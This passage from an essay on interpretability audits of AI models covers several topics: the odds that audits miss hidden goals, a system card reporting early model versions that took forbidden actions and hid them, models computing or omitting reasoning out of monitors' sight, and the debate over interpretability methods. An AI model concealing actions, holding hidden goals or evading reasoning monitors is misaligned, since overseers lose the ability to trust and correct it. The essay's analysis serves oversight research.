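With q = 10%, the result depends heavily on d:

| Chance that the audit finds an existing goal (d) | Probability of an unwanted goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

Auditing games are the best available way to estimate d, but they measure it for goals that researchers knew how to plant. A goal that arose by accident would have no documents describing it. It might affect behavior only in rare situations, or consist of several tendencies that no single feature represents. Nobody knows whether d for such a goal would be closer to 75% or 20%.

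A team looking for a planted goal needs only one good clue, and can then check its answer with the people who planted the goal. To show that a model has no unwanted goal, however, auditors would need an account of everything that affects the model's choices, including anything that takes effect only on a rare trigger, such as a backdoor. They would also need a statement of intent from outside the model to decide which of the goals they found were unwanted.

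### Audits before release in 2026

Developers now use interpretability on models they are about to release. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting on the model's abilities and risks. It described rare cases in which early versions took a forbidden action and then tried to hide it. Researchers found that features associated with concealment were active in such cases, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

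This comes close to checking the second requirement in the bridge example, because it concerns the reason for an action. But the researchers examined misconduct that somebody had already noticed. A feature called "concealment" might also respond to any text about hiding things.

Audits may become less informative as models improve. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how auditors examine models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. AISI has since tracked the conditions this oversight depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

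### Eight requirements for an audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out what an audit of a model's internals would have to achieve before regulators could rely on it. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* has eight requirements, which fall into four stages:

| Stage of the audit | Closest check in the V-model | Can current methods do it? |
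|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field define the safety properties | Writing high-level requirements | Not one of the two failures |
| Technical auditors find the relevant circuits and validate them | Recovering a description and testing whether it is faithful | They fail to find circuits automatically at scale |
| Someone translates the explanation into the experts' terms and estimates how much it covers | Review of a readable design document | They fail to do this faithfully with a measured coverage |
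| Auditors check that corrections last and have no side effects | Analysis of the effects of a change | Not one of the two failures |

The demand for a coverage estimate is the most useful part of this list. A doctor might accept the explanation "the model recommends a lower dose because the patient has kidney disease", but should also ask how many of the model's recommendations that explanation accounts for. Even high coverage would not rule out deception, because if an explanation covers 95% of a chatbot's answers, the misleading ones may all be in the other 5%.

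The first stage may be harder than the paper's list of failures suggests. The bridge example shows that deception has no definition comparable to a pharmacist's definition of an excessive dose, and better tools for finding circuits would not provide one.

### Written reasoning as a log

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles a log of one run and is much easier to read than an attribution graph. If a model writes "the engineer will be happier if I leave out the crack", a monitor can catch the deception without any knowledge of circuits. But the model may also compute things it never writes down.

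AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things on their own.

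The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing out their steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of monitorability but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Written reasoning that reveals a bad plan is still useful evidence, but finding no bad plan there is becoming weaker evidence that the model had none.

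### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to recover full designs. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, favours a pragmatic approach, in which researchers work on real models and judge a method by whether it helps with a measurable task. On this view, a detector that catches many lies is worth having even if nobody can explain how the model lies.

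Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the ambitious approach. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and considers this a long-term bet. He favours it mainly because he thinks a deep explanation is more likely to still hold when the model changes. A lie detector tuned on this year's chatbot may fail on next year's, and its developers may not notice, because they can test it only on lies they already know about.

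Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the ambitious programme can succeed. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. Aravantinos and Diehl gave the same reason for the missing low-level requirements.

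The cited evidence is discouraging. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in BERT, but it disappeared when they used a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

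Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in May 2025, two months after a team using a sparse autoencoder had helped to expose a goal planted in a model. They also doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation of about a paragraph, but engineers don't need one that short. An aircraft's design documents are too long for anyone to remember, so reviewers can use trace links to find the relevant part. Their point about rare cases is stronger, because a shorter description may omit the dangerous ones.

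Some researchers recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers look for a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. This avoids the search for circuits, but finding the pattern still requires answers labeled as honest or dishonest. As in the search for B, those labels can't go beyond what people know.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, would instead require developers to build models that are easier to inspect, with separate modules and permanent records for auditors. They warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model gives auditors false confidence. The warning applies to both pragmatic and ambitious work, since a lie detector with a good test score can mislead an auditor as easily as a neat diagram of a circuit.

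The pragmatists have the better case for the next few years, because developers are releasing models now and a partial check is better than none. But their methods produce alarms and logs, and only something like Gao's programme could produce a design layer. Its best results so far are circuits for quotation marks and brackets in small models, and no one has yet described a circuit for a goal.
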